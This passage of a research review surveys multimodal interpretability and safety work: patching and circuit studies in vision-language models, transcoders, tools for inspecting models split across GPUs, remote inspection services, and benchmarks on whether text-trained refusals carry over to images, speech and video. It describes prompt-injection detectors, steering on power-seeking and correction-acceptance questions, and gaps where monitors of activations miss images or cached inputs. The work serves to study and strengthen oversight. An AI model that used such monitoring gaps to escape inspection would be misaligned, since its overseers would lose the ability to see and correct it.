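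The 60–84% is weaker evidence than it looks because, if the question is the same and every position at one layer receives its activation from the yellow banana, all later layers compute exactly what they would have computed for the yellow banana. The answer therefore has to change whenever the model answers the two pictures differently. Patching only the image positions changed 51–84% of answers, while patching only the text positions changed 0–2%. This comparison is more informative because it shows that the colour information was still mostly at the image positions at the chosen layer.

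Patching the last position must work at some depth, because after the last layer the model computes its next token from that position alone. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches only the last position in a similar test with blue strawberries, and cites earlier work that found it the most important site in instruction-tuned models. The results probably disagree because the image positions matter in earlier layers and the last position in later ones. An inspector who applies a patching method from text models therefore needs to test several layers before concluding that a component has no effect.

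### The same task in words and in pictures

A circuit is a small set of components that together perform most of a particular task. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked whether a model uses the same circuit for a task in text and in images. They built text and image versions of five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling facts about people or landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene. In the counting task, the model received either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the objects, then answered the same question about how many there were.

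The researchers tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The models usually did better on text than on pictures. Gemma named the right colour 76.1% of the time from a description and 46.0% from a picture. Pixtral, however, counted better from pictures (66.1%) than from text (49.3%).

They treated each attention head or single MLP neuron, at a particular position, as one component. Because patching each of them separately would take too long, they used gradients to estimate all the effects at once, and added the highest-scoring components until the circuit was more than 80% faithful. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model:

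F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none).

D is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer to a different input. To measure D_circuit, the researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from that other input, and for D_none they replaced all of the model's activations. If D is 6 for the full model, D_circuit is 5 and D_none is 1, faithfulness is (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 80%. Averaged over the published results for each model and task, the circuits contain about 5% of the components for text and 13% for images.

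The researchers then divided each circuit into three parts: the components at the data (the list or the picture), those at the question, and those at the last position, where the model generates the answer. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, and corrected it for chance. The overlap was close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the answer. They describe the overall average of 18% as the share of components the two circuits have in common, which makes the overlap sound smaller than it is. Ignoring the correction for chance, two circuits of 100 components each with an overlap of 18% share about 30 components, out of about 170 different components in total.

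Circuits with low overlap can still do the same thing. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question parts of the text and image circuits, the circuits remained highly faithful, and the same was true when they swapped the answer parts. Swapping the data parts, however, reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen components. This last test was rougher because no word in a list corresponds to a particular patch of a picture, so the researchers had to make the swapped components active at every data position.

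The differences therefore seem to lie mainly in how the model processes the picture before using it to answer. Visual tokens also became more similar to the matching text tokens in deeper layers, which fits this interpretation. This comparison used activations from the same layer, so it is compatible with Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens enter the model already resembling text activations from its middle layers. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that this increase in similarity comes too late, after the question's tokens have already received information from the image.

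To test this, they ran the model once, saved the visual activations from later layers, and ran it again with those activations inserted into earlier layers. For counting in Gemma-3-12B, the best setting copied activations from around layer 36 to around layer 5. Across models and tasks, this "back-patching" raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between text and images. Gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen on factual recall to 17.8 points for Pixtral on judging mood. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of answering questions about photographs, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

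Back-patching also gives the image extra processing, which could explain the gains even if similarity to text plays no role. To check this, the researchers also back-patched text prompts and found smaller gains in roughly 79% of cases, which supports their explanation. But they chose the best layers for each model and task after trying many combinations, and don't report testing those layers on separate questions, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. Repeating the procedure several times generally lowered accuracy.

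These results mean that finding the components that recognise something in text does little to help an inspector find those that recognise it in a picture. The components that use what was recognised to produce an answer are somewhat more likely to be the same for text and pictures, and they function similarly even when they differ.

### How transcoders and attribution graphs work

Patching can show that a neuron matters without showing what it represents, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP block, trained to produce the same output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activations at one point in the network, a transcoder connects a block's input to its output.

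Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLP blocks in Gemma-3-4B. For a block's input x, it computes the feature activations

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It keeps only the 48 largest activations and computes the output

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature adds to the output. The part of the original block's output that the transcoder misses is

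e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x).

Researchers summarise these errors as the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the block's outputs. An FVU of 0 means the predictions are perfect, and an FVU of 1 means they are no better than always predicting the average output.

The training data consisted of 144,000 text sequences, 144,000 captioned pictures from ImageNet and 72,000 examples from the Cauldron, a collection of questions about images. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Yang and colleagues report that the FVU was lower in every layer when they trained on text and images than when they trained on text alone, with the largest difference in the middle layers. But they measured each version on its own kind of data, so we can't tell from this comparison how well a transcoder trained only on text would reproduce the model's processing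 of images.

An attribution graph uses these features to trace how the model arrived at one output for one prompt. The researchers fix the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the set of active features at their values for that prompt. What remains is a linear calculation, in which contributions simply add up. The contribution of a source feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

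where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the amount by which the input to t changes for each unit of that activation. The total input to t is the sum of all its incoming contributions.

For example, a "planet" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Mars" feature contributes 2 to the Mars feature's input. A "fruit" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6. If the errors of earlier transcoders contribute 0.3, the total is 1.7. The graph shows these errors as separate error nodes. They make the sum correct, but nobody knows what they represent, so a graph explains little when error nodes supply much of the total.

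The weight w depends on the fixed attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the source position. This could matter for safety if, for instance, an inspector needs to know why a model attended to a line of instructions hidden in a screenshot.

### What Yang and colleagues found in Gemma

Computing one graph took about 20 minutes on an H100. Finding examples that activate roughly 1,000 of its features took another 20 GPU-hours. People then looked at the examples, labelled the features and grouped similar ones by hand. The general dataset wasn't enough to interpret the features for a picture of a sea otter, but adding 30 sea otter pictures made them much easier to interpret.

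The sea otter's graph included a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the language model still groups things partly by appearance, separately from their meaning. They found that features combining an object's appearance with its meaning appear mostly from around layer 20 onward.

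In a picture of an unfinished sum, 1 + 2, they found features for numerals, for objects in groups of three and for mathematical operations, and they suggest that the model does part of the calculation with visual features. However, they acknowledge that they can't easily tell a feature that helps compute the answer from one that only represents it, so this case is suggestive at most.

Another picture showed a six-fingered hand, which the model described as having five fingers. The graph contained a path from the image through a visual "hand" feature to the number five. The researchers found no feature for six, and the model scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits. It apparently relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting the fingers. The graph begins after the image encoder, so it can't show whether the encoder failed to represent the sixth finger or the language model didn't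 use that information. To find out, researchers would have to inspect the encoder separately or patch in the visual tokens from a picture where the model counts correctly.

The best causal evidence comes from pictures of planets with the prompt "This is the planet". Yang and colleagues changed features with the update

h ← h + Δz · d,

where h is the residual stream, Δz is the change they wanted in the feature's activation and d is the vector that the feature adds to the output. In the run on a picture of Mars, they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth. The later features and the final output changed to ones related to Earth. This is what should happen if the graph has found a real path from the picture to the answer.

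Yang and colleagues ran these interventions on the substitute model, in which transcoders had replaced all the MLP blocks. Small transcoder errors can add up across blocks, so the original Gemma might not react the same way. Yang and colleagues also judged the changes by eye and reported no success rate over a set of images. The same update could be applied to the original model, and testing it on a few hundred images would be a much stronger test.

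These findings all come from one model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers think some of the difficulties may be specific to Gemma's image encoder or to how its image tokens attend to one another. They also often found many near-duplicate visual features active at once, which makes the graphs harder to simplify.

### Grounding and hallucination

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, studied the same version of Gemma with different transcoders. They trained these on 500 million tokens, first on text and then on a mixture of images and text, with 40,960 features per layer. The average FVU was 0.049, meaning that the transcoders left about 5% of the variance unexplained. Sparse autoencoders of the same size scored 0.048, so the two methods reconstructed the blocks' outputs about equally well.

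The researchers then used transcoders and sparse autoencoders to find the image patches that contributed most to a word in a caption, such as a noun or an adjective. Removing the ten patches found with transcoders generally lowered the word's probability more than removing the ten found with sparse autoencoders. However, the published evidence consists of examples, with no average over the dataset.

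They also paired images with questions such as "What is the capital of France?". Removing the ten patches with the highest scores had almost no effect on the answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the transcoders respond specifically to real links between image and text, but if the model doesn't need the image, removing any ten patches should have almost no effect, even if the method chose them badly. The graphs also had few connections between the image and the answer, which is better evidence, though it too comes from examples.

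Finally, Damianos and colleagues tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination. They used 150 answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. A simple classifier used five properties of each graph, including how far information travelled between tokens and how evenly the activation was distributed over features. It reached an AUC of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. The average distance between tokens was slightly shorter in graphs for hallucinated answers, at 64.5 positions against 69.6 for correct ones. Differences in question or answer length could partly explain this, and the classifier didn't account for them.

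The study also casts doubt on how readable the features are. Only 4 of the 40,960 features responded to a single token (a word or word fragment), while 45 responded to all 2,413 tokens the researchers analysed. Requiring a single token is too strict, since a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy". But more than half of the features responded to between 21 and 100 different tokens, and a person would often struggle to find one description that fits them all.

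### Circuits in a model that generates images

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied transcoders to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into a picture. The model shows what changes when the output is an image, though it isn't a language model. It processes text and image positions with separate weights and exchanges information between them through attention. It runs the same network four times, removing some noise from the picture each time.

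The activations change so much from step to step that the researchers had to give each transcoder the step as an additional input. Without this input, the transcoders for text positions had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. In graphs for 20 image features, 89.9% of the contributions came from text positions in the first step, but only 5.4% did in the last. Suppressing text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two never did. A filter that tried to block harmful content by suppressing text features would therefore have to act early.

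Mazur and colleagues tested their interventions more rigorously than Yang and colleagues. They used a transcoder only in the block containing the changed feature and ran the rest of the original model unchanged. Annotators then compared the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. In one experiment, suppressing the "dog" features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. The researchers had also found a feature in the graph that seemed to prevent cats from appearing whenever the prompt mentioned a dog. When they reversed this feature and suppressed the dog features less strongly, a cat appeared in 36.1% of pictures.

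In another experiment, they asked for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. The unmodified model produced the requested colour in 36.2% of pictures, and suppressing its feature for red raised this to 56.2%. Suppressing three more features chosen from the attribution graph raised it to 82.1%. This further increase might have come simply from changing more features, so the researchers also tried three that tend to be active together with the red feature, which can be found without a graph. That gave 76.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in fewer pictures, 13.8% compared with 21.7%. The advantage of the graph was therefore mainly precision, and it didn't hold for every prompt. When the prompt asked for a blue strawberry, suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object every time.

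The graphs also leave a lot unexplained. For features at image positions, labelled sources accounted for 46% of the total input on average and error nodes for 30%. For features at text positions, labelled sources accounted for 84%. The graphs cover only the first part of the network and omit 38 later blocks that process text and image together.

### Whether methods for language carry over

Some people would argue that images and sound need little interpretability research of their own, because methods that work on language will carry over and researchers only have to check for unexpected problems. Image vectors enter the same residual stream as text vectors and pass through the same layers, and patching works on any vector. Researchers also haven't yet shown, even in text, that circuit tracing solves a practical safety problem better than simpler methods. If the main uncertainty is whether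 the approach works at all, it makes sense to resolve that first in the modality researchers understand best.

Words supply ready-made labels for features, but a model may use visual properties that have no name. Models may also process modalities differently, for example by letting image positions attend to one another in both directions while text positions attend only to earlier positions. Interpretability methods may be easier to develop on images, partly because image generators can be much smaller than language models of comparable ability. The ideal output for an image task is also sometimes known. A network trained to compress and restore a picture should return the same picture, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word in a sentence.

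Lin and colleagues partly agree that methods carry over. Their survey concludes that the main methods for language models can be extended to multimodal models without complex changes, but that useful insights often require careful adaptation. In February 2025, they described extracting circuits for particular tasks from multimodal models as an open problem. Nikankin and colleagues extracted such circuits later that year, using an established method and an adapted version of a standard software library. Researchers applied transcoders to multimodal models in 2026. Neither advance required a new kind of analysis, which supports the view that methods carry over.

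Findings from text models carry over less well. Lin and colleagues cite work that traced factual recall in language models to MLP blocks in the middle layers, while a similar analysis of a diffusion model found visual concepts such as style distributed across the layers of the denoising network. Results from Salazar and colleagues and from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues show that the usual place to patch a text model can be wrong for a vision-language model. Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the components that process a list and those that process a picture. An inspector who found a circuit for dangerous requests in text and monitored only its components could miss the same requests in images.

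The software needs adapting to each type of model. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* covers four families of vision-language models and uses a separate adapter for each, because images enter the networks in different ways. Labelling features also takes more computation. Yang and colleagues estimate that, in unfavourable cases, the 256 tokens of an image provide no more information about a model's features than a single text token does.

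We think the argument is right about the basic methods but underestimates the work the check requires. The check requires finding the relevant layers and positions again for each kind of model, and probably for each modality and prompt format. None of the circuit studies described here covers sound or video, so they don't show how much the methods must be adapted for those modalities.

The point about usefulness is harder to answer, because the circuits in these studies are for tasks such as counting, naming colours and recognising planets, and none is for refusing a harmful request or deceiving a user. *DifFRACT* compares its graphs with a simpler way of choosing features and finds a modest advantage for the graphs in one task. The hallucination classifier is closer to something a safety team might use, but Damianos and colleagues compared it only with guessing, so it is unclear whether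 a simple probe would have done better.

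## Running interpretability tools on models split across machines

Probing, patching and circuit tracing depend on software that can read or change any activation in the model. When a model is split across several GPUs, the software must first find which GPU holds the activation and whether its copy is complete. Several groups have built tools for this since 2024, but they tested them almost entirely on text models, so their results concern access and speed and provide little evidence about what visual or audio activations represent.

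### Which activations are complete on one GPU

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes only some of the MLP neurons and attention heads. The GPUs then add their partial results, which gives each one the complete residual stream, as AWS's *Tensor Parallelism (TP)* describes. A residual stream probe can therefore run on any one of them.

When a model is split across GPUs, an experiment on a few neurons may need to change values on more than one of them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in one MLP block to 10 makes the model reverse its meaning, for example by producing "lie" instead of "truth". If two GPUs each held half of the block's 14,336 neurons, in order, the first would have neurons 394 and 5490 and the second would have 8929. A researcher who changed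 only the neurons on the first GPU might see no reversal and wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

Changing the residual stream can also go wrong. In the earlier example, machine A contributed 3 and machine B contributed −2, for a total of 1. Suppose an inspector wants to add 2 to that total. If the software adds 2 on both machines before they combine their shares, the total becomes 5 instead of 3. If it adds 2 after they combine them, it has to change both machines' copies of the total. Otherwise the machines will continue with different vectors and compute something the undivided model never would.

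The final vocabulary scores are also split across processors. In AWS's example, eight processors each score 25,136 vocabulary entries, and the software can pick the highest-scoring entry without collecting all the scores. A logit lens that lists the top five entries can collect the five best from each processor and choose from those 40. To compute exact probabilities, it also needs the sum of the exponentiated scores from each processor.

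According to AWS, sequence parallelism adds a further complication for prompts because the processors divide the prompt's tokens among themselves between communication steps. If a prompt were just an image with 256 visual tokens, each of eight processors would have complete vectors for 32 of them.

Tensor parallelism requires so much communication that it becomes inefficient beyond a single server, according to AWS's *Parallelism Techniques for LLM Inference*. For models too large for one server, Red Hat's *Distributed inference with vLLM* (2025) recommends pipeline parallelism, which splits the model between layers. If operators combine the two, an inspector has to collect layers from different servers and pieces of each layer from different GPUs.

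| Method | Complete on one GPU | Incomplete or elsewhere | What the inspector has to gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | The residual stream, after the GPUs add their shares | MLP neurons, attention heads and vocabulary scores | The missing neurons, heads or scores from every GPU |
| Tensor and sequence parallelism | The residual stream for some prompt positions, between communication steps | The other prompt positions | The vectors from every GPU, in their original order |
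| Pipeline parallelism | All activations in the GPU's own layers | All other layers; the output matrix is usually with the last ones | The chosen layers, and the output matrix for a logit lens |
| Expert parallelism | An expert's neurons, for the tokens sent to it | The other experts' neurons and the tokens sent to them | The neurons, with each token's position and the router's weights |

With expert parallelism, the inspector needs the weight the router gives each expert, because the layer multiplies each expert's output by that weight before adding it to the residual stream. If one expert has a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, a strongly active neuron in the second may have little effect.

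### Recording activations in a single pass

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) presents a logit lens for models under tensor parallelism. While the model generates its answer, the software saves the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the block at each chosen layer, so the model only has to run once. When the answer is complete, it decodes all the saved vectors together and keeps only the highest-scoring words.

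Waiting until the end saves memory, because a full set of scores for Llama's 128,256 vocabulary entries is about 31 times as long as an activation vector in the 8B model. But nobody sees the readings until the model has finished, so the method is better suited to later analysis than to stopping a harmful answer.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the software generated 500 tokens in 20 seconds, while the baseline program took 833 seconds. Across the three answer lengths tested, the software generated 20 to 25 tokens a second and the baseline generated 0.6. Much of the difference is probably due to the baseline running the model again for every layer. None of the paper's speed tables includes a run with recording switched off, so they don't show how much recording slows the model down. The baseline's hardware is also unclear, because the paper describes it as running on one GPU in one passage and on four in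 another.

Desai and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-70B at about 20 tokens a second. All their models were text-only. They ran every test on a single server with four GPUs, so the results don't show how much the method slows down when activations have to travel between servers.

Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. One table compares average speeds across five models, but its caption still has a note to replace dummy values with measured results, so those averages shouldn't count as evidence. The abstract gives speeds of up to 100 tokens a second, while the fastest run in the detailed runtime table reached 27.8.

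The software can also steer the model while it generates. Desai and colleagues took activations from two contrasting runs, y⁺ and y⁻, and used the difference between them as a direction:

v = (y⁺ − y⁻) / ‖y⁺ − y⁻‖, h′ = h + αv.

Here α sets the strength of the change. The tests used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to accept correction. At layer 35 of the 70B model, increasing α steadily raised the model's preference for the target answer, while earlier layers had much weaker effects. The published results also list layers 35 and 62 for the 8B model, which has only 32 layers, so at least those entries must be wrong. The finding that steering works under tensor parallelism is plausible, but the exact strengths need checking.

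### Visual tokens and the memory they take up

At each step, the software saves only the vectors for the most recently generated token. This is a serious limitation for multimodal models, because they process the whole prompt, including the visual tokens, before they generate the first word of the answer. The software therefore doesn't save the vectors for any of the visual tokens or the prompt's text, including any instructions an attacker has hidden there.

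If the software saves activations only while the model generates its answer, the image can still affect the saved vectors, since generated words draw on the visual tokens through attention. For example, an inspector might see "knife" become more likely as the model writes. But methods such as LatentLens and VELens read the visual tokens themselves, so they would not work unless the software also saved activations during the pass over the prompt, which takes more memory.

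For T tokens, vectors of width d, L layers and C types of activation, at two bytes per number, the memory needed is

bytes = 2 · T · d · L · C.

Llama-3.1-70B has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. Saving one type of activation for a 1,500-token answer takes 2 × 1,500 × 8,192 × 80 ≈ 1.97 billion bytes, or about 2 gigabytes. Saving all three types takes about 5.9 gigabytes.

If a multimodal model of the same size receives a one-minute video as 60 frames, with 256 visual tokens per frame, it has to process 15,360 tokens. Storing their activations takes about 20 gigabytes for one type of activation and 60 for three. Each GPU that Desai and colleagues used has 48 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights already take up much of that. The software could move the activations to ordinary memory or a disk, but this takes time, and an operator with thousands of users would soon run out of space.

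Inspectors can avoid saving most of this data if they know what they are looking for. Saving eight of the 80 layers reduces the 20 gigabytes to 2. If the software applies a linear probe to each vector and saves only the score, all 80 layers need about 2.5 megabytes. But the discarded activations are then unavailable for answering other questions about the same video.

### Hooks inside a serving engine

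Companies usually run models with specialised software that serves many users at once but often gives no access to activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. The operator lists the activations to capture in a configuration file, and the plug-in saves or changes them as the model runs.

The plug-in can capture chosen layers and token positions, so in principle it could record visual tokens, but none of its published uses involves images. The example configuration is for Granite 3.1 8B, a text model from IBM, and selects 41 attention heads in layers 6 to 19. One application uses such heads to detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It measures how much of the heads' attention goes to the original instruction, and a low share suggests an attack. Under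 tensor parallelism, the 41 heads may be on different GPUs, and the plug-in's code includes a step that merges the recorded data.

Another application, closer to what a safety team would want for an AI agent, reads the last token of the prompt before the agent acts and estimates the probability that the next action follows an injected instruction. Unlike the logit lens of Desai and colleagues, it gives a result early enough to block the action.

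Ko and colleagues say that version 1 slows generation only slightly, but they don't publish a measurement. The choice of engine can affect speed more than the recording does. The developers of *vLLM Lens*, another vLLM add-on, estimate that interpretability tools built on the Transformers library run about ten times slower than vLLM. Their estimate suggests that a tool's speed in a research notebook is a poor guide to its speed in a deployed service.

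### Training lenses and transcoders for large models

Some interpretability tools need training before anyone can use them. A tuned lens, for instance, needs a correction for each layer, and for a vector of width d, a full correction has d² + d parameters. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, replace it with

I + (α/r)BA,

where I leaves the vector unchanged, B and A are two narrow matrices and α is a fixed scale. The number r limits how complex the correction can be. This version has 2dr + d parameters, including a constant vector. With a width of 8,192 and r set to 64, each correction has 1.06 million parameters instead of 67 million.

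The smaller lenses use little enough memory to be placed throughout a large model. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 of them on Llama-3.3-70B, with six in each of the 80 layers and two more at the ends. Their weights, gradients and other training state needed 6.1 gigabytes on each GPU, while full-size lenses would have needed 388. The model's weights were spread over 96 GPUs, four in each of 24 servers, and the software gathered any activations split across GPUs before passing them to a lens.

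Pettyjohn and colleagues also trained lenses on Llama-3.1-405B for eight steps. The training error fell, but they describe the run only as a demonstration of the system. It shows that the software can run on a model of this size, but the usefulness of the lenses remains untested.

Even on the 70B model, the benefit for safety was mixed. The researchers inserted the same kind of prompt injection into questions from ten datasets and tried to detect it from the lenses' readings. The trained lenses had an average AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.862 for the logit lens, which needs no training. On the 8B model, the logit lens did better, with 0.920 against 0.893. Because training takes so much computing power, it probably makes sense for an inspector to try the logit lens first.

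Another experiment gives a better reason to study large models directly. In the 8B model, five attention heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic signal the lenses detected. In the 70B model, the top five accounted for only about 10%, and disabling the heads the lenses flagged was no more effective than disabling random ones. This intervention, if developed on the smaller model, would therefore not have worked on the larger one.

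Memory also limits the length of the input during training. With the 8B model on one 40-gigabyte GPU, the standard training method ran out of memory beyond 2,048 tokens. Methods that compare only part of the vocabulary worked at 4,096 tokens but not at 8,192. At 256 tokens per frame, 4,096 tokens is enough for 16 video frames and no text.

Transcoders become expensive even faster. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, provide software for training cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature read at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. This avoids having many copies of the same feature in an attribution graph, but it needs connections between every pair of layers. For L layers, width d and e times as many features as the width, the number of parameters is

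N = [L(L − 1)/2 + L] · e · d².

Llama-3.2-1B, the largest model they used, has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. With 65,536 features per layer, 32 times the width, the formula gives about 18 billion parameters, many times more than the model itself has. With the same ratio of features to width, Gemma-3-4B would need about 125 billion, and a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B about 7 trillion.

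The transcoder therefore has to be split between GPUs too. Draye and colleagues give each GPU some of the features and add up the partial outputs, much as tensor parallelism does with neurons. Training on about 300 million tokens of text took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The researchers saved the model's activations beforehand and compressed them from about 20 terabytes to about 4, which introduced an error of 12.5%.

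The resulting transcoder explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The single-layer transcoders that Damianos and colleagues trained on Gemma explained about 95%, but the models, data and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Leaving a quarter of the variance unexplained would be a serious problem for an inspector who wanted to rule out a dangerous feature, because the feature could be in the part that the transcoder misses.

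### Remote inspection services

Most researchers don't have enough GPUs to run the largest open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They argue that this is partly because large models are hard to run.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US service that runs open models for researchers. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and the software sends it to the service as a list of operations. For a model under tensor parallelism, every GPU receives the whole list but has only its own slice of the weights. One GPU collects the results and returns the values the researcher asked for. Petals, an earlier system for running models on volunteers' computers, instead has to send activations back to the researcher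 for each custom change.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe this setup for Llama-3.1-405B. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also features FLUX.1-Schnell, the image generator that Mazur and colleagues studied, but no language model that takes images as input. According to the site, researchers can have other models loaded on request, so this absence may reflect what people have asked for more than a technical limit.

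In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) set up a compatible service in Germany and tested it with 16 researchers from seven countries. The largest model in regular use was a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, which took up five GPUs. Spreading a model over several GPUs occasionally caused crashes, and downloading activations sometimes took half an hour. The 20 gigabytes in the video example would take about as long, 27 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Users asked to run more of the analysis on the server, which would avoid many of these downloads.

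A partner university also hosted Llama 4 Maverick, which accepts images, but Heithoff and colleagues describe no experiments with it. They are considering adding multimodal models and plan to study whether splitting a model affects interpretability results.

The table compares the largest model that each project used and whose permission an outside inspector would need.

| Project | Largest model shown | Images | Whose permission is needed |
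|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens and steering, Desai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | No | Whoever controls the weights and the GPUs |
| vLLM Hook, Ko and colleagues | Granite 3.1 8B in the example configuration | No published use | The service's operator, who has to install it |
| Trained lenses, Pettyjohn and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B; Llama-3.1-405B for eight steps | No | Whoever controls the weights and the GPUs |
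| NDIF, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | Llama-3.1-405B | An image generator is available | NDIF, for models with open weights |
| eDIF, Heithoff and colleagues | A 70B DeepSeek-R1 model in regular use | No experiments described | eDIF, which selected the pilot's users |
| CLT-Forge, Draye and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | No | Whoever controls the weights and the GPUs |

For open models, the main obstacle is the cost of hardware, and remote services can remove much of it. Inspecting closed models requires the company's cooperation. The company could run software like NDIF's on its own servers and let outside inspectors send experiments without giving them the weights. But it would have to restrict what the experiments can return, because software that can read any part of a model could also be used to copy the weights. Inspectors would then depend on the company to set those limits fairly.

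### When the encoder runs on separate machines

An operator can also run a multimodal model's encoder on separate machines. The encoder processes each picture once, while the language model runs again for every word it generates, so the two need different amounts of hardware. The encoder's machines compute the visual tokens and send them to the machines running the language model.

A tool attached only to the language model can't record any trace of a picture earlier than the visual tokens. It misses the original pixels and any changes the service made, such as resizing or cropping. If a warning sign in the corner of a photograph doesn't appear in any activation, the tool can't show whether the encoder failed to recognise the sign or the service cropped it out.

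Attaching a second tool to the encoder would help, but the inspector has to match its recordings with those from the first tool. When many users send pictures at once, both tools must label their recordings of each request with the same request number. If different companies run the two parts of the model, both companies have to agree to this.

Caching can leave gaps in either recording. A service may store a picture's visual tokens and reuse them when the same picture comes in again. The encoder then doesn't run, so a tool attached to it records nothing. The language model may also reuse its stored results for a picture at the start of a prompt, which causal masking makes safe. A tool that saves activations as the model computes them would then record none for that picture. An inspector could turn off caching for the requests under study, or save the activations from the first run along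 with the cached results.

None of the projects in the table reports a test on a service of this kind. If the encoder's weights are public, an inspector can at least run a known picture through a separate copy of the encoder and compare the result with the visual tokens that reached the language model. The two should match apart from small numerical differences. If they don't, something changed the picture or its vectors on the way, and a tool attached only to the language model would not have revealed the change.

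## Testing behaviour in text, images, sound and video

An inspector who can't record a model's activations can still send it requests and read its answers, no matter how many machines it runs on. The studies in this section tested whole multimodal models or finished services. None of them compared a split model with an undivided one, so their results are only about multimodality.

### Why refusals learned on text may not carry over

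Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests after its main training. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, including refusals, and preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more likely. Most of the examples are text because harmful requests with pictures or recordings are harder to collect. Multimodal models therefore typically inherit their refusals from the language model inside them, as D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*.

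A request produces different activations as a picture or a recording than as text, partly because of the modality gap. The model may then understand a harmful request but not refuse it. Inputs that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, someone might send a photograph of bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner and ask, "What's the best way to mix these?" Mixing the two products releases a toxic gas.

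In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much refusals depend on the text and how much on the image. For each of 472 harmful intents, they combined eight image conditions with three kinds of text: a harmful request, an unrelated harmless request, and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. This gave about 11,300 tests for each of ten vision-language models.

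When the text was harmful, the image made little difference in most models. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of these requests without an image and 98.1% with a harmful one. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, refusals fell from 90.7% to 76.9%. When the text was a neutral instruction and the image was a harmful picture, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4%. All ten models refused more often when the image contained harmful writing instead, with rates from 61.7% to 100%.

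The models therefore seem to recognise harm more reliably in words than in pictures, even when the words are shown in an image. But models may also fail to refuse because a picture doesn't make clear which activity it shows. The researchers also selected intents that models usually refuse as text, so the results may not apply to less obviously harmful requests.

### Matched requests in several modalities

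In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) check whether a model has understood an input before they judge its answer. They turned 972 harmful requests, in eight categories such as fraud and physical harm, into 24 versions each, making 23,328 tests. Four versions use one modality; eight pair text with an image, a video or speech; and twelve combine text and speech with an image or a video.

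For each input, the model also receives a harmless question that asks it to describe what it perceives. Five language models vote on whether the description is right, whether the answer to the original request is harmful, and whether it is a refusal. People decide the cases where the vote is 3–2. The harmful-answer rate A is

A = (inputs understood and answered harmfully) / (inputs understood),

and the refusal rate R counts refusals in the same way. If a model understands 60 of 100 recordings and gives harmful answers to 15 of those, A is 25%, not 15%. A model therefore can't get a good result just by mishearing.

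The researchers combine the two rates into a safety score,

S = (1 − A)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5,

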